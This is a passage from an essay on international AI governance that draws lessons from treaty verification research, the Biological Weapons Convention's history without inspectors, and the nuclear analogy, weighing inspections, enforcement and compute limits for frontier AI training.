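A third analysis, the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Who Watches?*, examines who carried out inspections under 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. Countries inspected each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms (95%) in two-country agreements, but in only 53% of those in larger agreements. *Who Watches?* concludes that governments should begin with direct oversight of AI laboratories and build an international inspectorate later. That doesn't quite follow, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted each other's inspectors in return for being able to inspect the other side, whereas a laboratory cannot inspect the government that oversees it.

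All these results come from two-day projects, and one treaty may contain several of the 99 mechanisms, so they are not 99 separate cases. The results are useful for describing what states have written down, but they do not measure whether the agreements worked.

### Do treaties work?

For a 2022 review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, researchers collected 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among three or more countries, and pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall. Poirier and Hoffman summarise these findings for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

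In this second group, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design choice that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

There are good reasons to doubt that this holds for AI, though if it did, much of the work on verification would be of little use. The review left out agreements between two countries, so it excluded START I and the 1987 missile treaty, which had the strongest inspections. It also pooled security treaties with human rights treaties, where oversight often means a committee reading governments' reports about themselves. Enforcement also usually depends on oversight, because members need evidence of a breach before they can punish anyone fairly.

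Members of an agreement who have the power to punish violations may not use it in time. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention that bans them. The other members suspended some of its rights in 2021, years after the attacks.

The brief's title claims more than its evidence supports. The world has over 250,000 treaties, so even if each of the 224 studies had examined a different one, they would have covered fewer than one in a thousand. Finding no measurable effect is also different from finding that there was no effect, and *Adapting interventions to new contexts*, a guide for public health researchers, warns against confusing the two. In the review's favour, its plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that the researchers decided to compare subjects and enforcement mechanisms before they had the results.

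The hardest problem in judging whether treaties change behavior is that governments choose which ones to join. In a 2005 dispute over an International Monetary Fund rule on currency restrictions, the political scientist Jana von Stein argued that the rule mostly attracted countries that would have complied anyway. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replied that a treaty can both attract such countries and constrain them. That must be right in principle, just as a gym can attract people who already exercise and still get them to exercise more.

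A treaty can also look worse than it is because of which countries sign it. In the review, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, and Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards. Human rights monitors have also become stricter, so a country can appear to get worse after signing even if its conduct hasn't changed.

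### The talks that produced nothing

Studies of signed treaties leave out the negotiations that failed. Suppose rivals tried 100 times to reach an agreement and demanded inspections in 40 of those attempts.

| | Attempts | Signed | Kept | Kept, as a share of signed | Kept, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With inspections | 40 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 20% |
| Without inspections | 60 | 45 | 27 | 60% | 45% |

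Governments may demand inspections mainly from the rivals they trust least, and talks with those rivals would have been difficult even without the demand. With these invented numbers, a researcher could therefore be wrong to recommend inspections after seeing only the signed treaties, or to recommend dropping the demand after seeing every attempt.

Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* improves the data by listing agreements that governments have proposed since 1945, including some they never signed. But even a complete list would miss the ideas that officials dropped because they knew the other side would refuse. This matters a great deal for AI, since a proposal to inspect Chinese and American laboratories could fail long before there was a treaty to study. The Biological Weapons Convention lets researchers study both an agreement and a failure to agree, because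 its members signed a ban and later could not agree on how to verify compliance.

### A ban without inspectors

President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, when the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It prohibits members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. They may keep germs and toxins in the types and amounts needed for medical, protective or other peaceful work, so whether a sample of anthrax is legal can depend on what its owner intends to do with it.

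An early British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention provided for investigations of suspected breaches. The Soviet Union opposed them, and the final text does not provide for inspectors. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union then expanded the weapons programme it had promised to give up. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that officially made medicines and vaccines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials suspected a leak from the site, but nobody could make the Soviet Union open it to inspectors, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

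Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, helped expose the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. American and Russian scientists then worked out where the Sverdlovsk victims had been before they fell ill, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

Russia agreed in 1992 to let British and American experts visit its laboratories, but the visits ended within a few years and the main military laboratories stayed closed to them. Paying for disposal worked better. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) reports that the United States allocated more than $1 billion a year to programmes that secured and eliminated nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in the former Soviet Union. Some of the money helped dismantle a huge anthrax factory in Kazakhstan.

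The convention had some value, because it gave Britain and the United States a written promise to confront Soviet leaders with after Pasechnik revealed the Soviet programme. But it did not stop that programme, the largest known biological weapons effort, and some of the countries that complied most faithfully no longer wanted the weapons.

### The protocol talks of 2001

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating an inspection protocol in 1995. By spring 2001 the chair had a draft of about 200 pages. Under the draft, countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and vaccine plants, a new organisation would visit some of them at random, and members could ask for an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak.

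On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and said that no rewording would fix it. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat and would expose biodefence work and companies' secrets. Several governments disliked parts of the draft, but the American refusal was decisive. The talks worked by consensus, and the other governments gave up. Tefera and colleagues say that the major powers that blocked this protocol are now resisting rules on autonomous weapons.

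The American argument had some merit, because a vaccine plant can legally own the equipment a weapons plant needs, and its staff can clean a tank before visitors arrive. Supporters replied that the protocol only had to make cheating riskier, not prove compliance, and that it would do so by forcing a cheating government to keep up false declarations that a visitor or defector might expose.

Six weeks later the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ factory made from commercial equipment, to learn what an enemy could do. The United States considered this work defensive and legal. If another country had done the same, American officials would probably have called it a weapons programme. A rule based on purpose therefore gives even an honest government a reason for secrecy, which makes the trade-off between transparency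 and security especially severe.

Inspectors with enough power can make progress in detecting biological weapons programs. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported roughly 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons agents. But getting that admission took four years, even though Iraq had been defeated and was under sanctions.

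Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are still discussing verification. In August 2026 they had five negotiating days left to finish recommendations for a 2027 review conference, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Working mostly in small groups, they had made progress on a system for reviewing new science, but they disagreed sharply about controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. On 7 December António Guterres told them that the convention had helped prevent catastrophe for more than 50 years but still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The convention may have helped, but armies' doubts about biological weapons would also explain much of that record.

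### Biology and AI under the six questions

The last column of the table assumes, as earlier, that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold every two years.

| | Nuclear bomb material | Biological weapons | Training a frontier model now | Matching that model in four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Good, since plants are specialised and leave traces | Poor | Good for the site, poor for its purpose | Poor, with a hundredth of the compute |
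| Civilian value | Moderate | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| Capable actors | A few dozen countries | Most countries with a drug industry | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Many companies and countries |
| Ownership | Mostly governments | Companies, universities and armies | Mostly companies | Companies and perhaps individuals |
| Speed of change | Slow | Slow in 1972, fast now | Very fast | Very fast |
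| Prize for being first | Large in 1945 | Small | Possibly decisive | Small |

Frontier training is more like nuclear material than biology today, at least in how visible it is and how few can do it, but it will become more like biology as the cost falls. That favours an early agreement. Purpose has been hard to judge under the convention, which is another reason to limit training runs by size. The most useful mechanism to borrow from biology may be the search of Iraq's import records, since records of chip sales could be searched in a similar way.

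The most worrying difference between AI and biological weapons is how much a government might expect to gain by cheating on a ban. Few generals expected biological weapons to win a war, yet the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale. A government that thought AI might win a war would be more tempted to cheat, so an AI ban that, like the convention, had no inspections would probably do worse. This prediction rests on one case, and a government's fear of losing control of its own AI could make cheating less tempting.

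### The nuclear analogy

Biology has influenced proposals for AI much less than nuclear weapons have. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early years of the technology, strategy between rivals, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

Critics of the analogy point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, mostly software, which private companies are developing very quickly. Governments also lack the shared sense of danger that followed Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the analogy has three uses that survive them:

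- It supplies concepts. Some strategists have adapted nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power holds back because rivals could sabotage its AI projects.
- It supplies warnings. Soviet spies got into the American bomb project despite its extreme security, and the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope of keeping a secret lead.
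- It makes radical ideas respectable. Serious people proposed international ownership of atomic energy in 1946, so a similar proposal for AI is at least not absurd.

The first and third uses are fairly safe because, unlike the second, they don't depend on AI behaving like nuclear weapons. If AI differs too much from nuclear weapons for the success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to be encouraging, the failure of the Baruch Plan can't simply count as a warning either. Ord's lesson applies to AI better than most, since ideas can leak from an AI laboratory at least as easily as they leaked from Los Alamos.

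Hatz's review has its own selection problem. It included only English-language works that examined a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, so it would probably have missed a short article arguing that the comparison is useless. Researchers who chose the analogy unsurprisingly found uses for it. Hatz also notes that early works studied the 1940s while later ones turned to inspection and arms control treaties, and suspects that the best comparison may change faster than researchers can publish.

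The works on domestic safety rules are the most optimistic, and they mostly borrow existing mechanisms. In many countries, nuclear operators must carry insurance and are liable for accidents up to a fixed limit, even if a supplier was at fault. A government could impose something similar on AI developers without trusting a rival or predicting how a race will end. It would still have to set the limit, and insurers have far too little experience with AI accidents to price the risk well.
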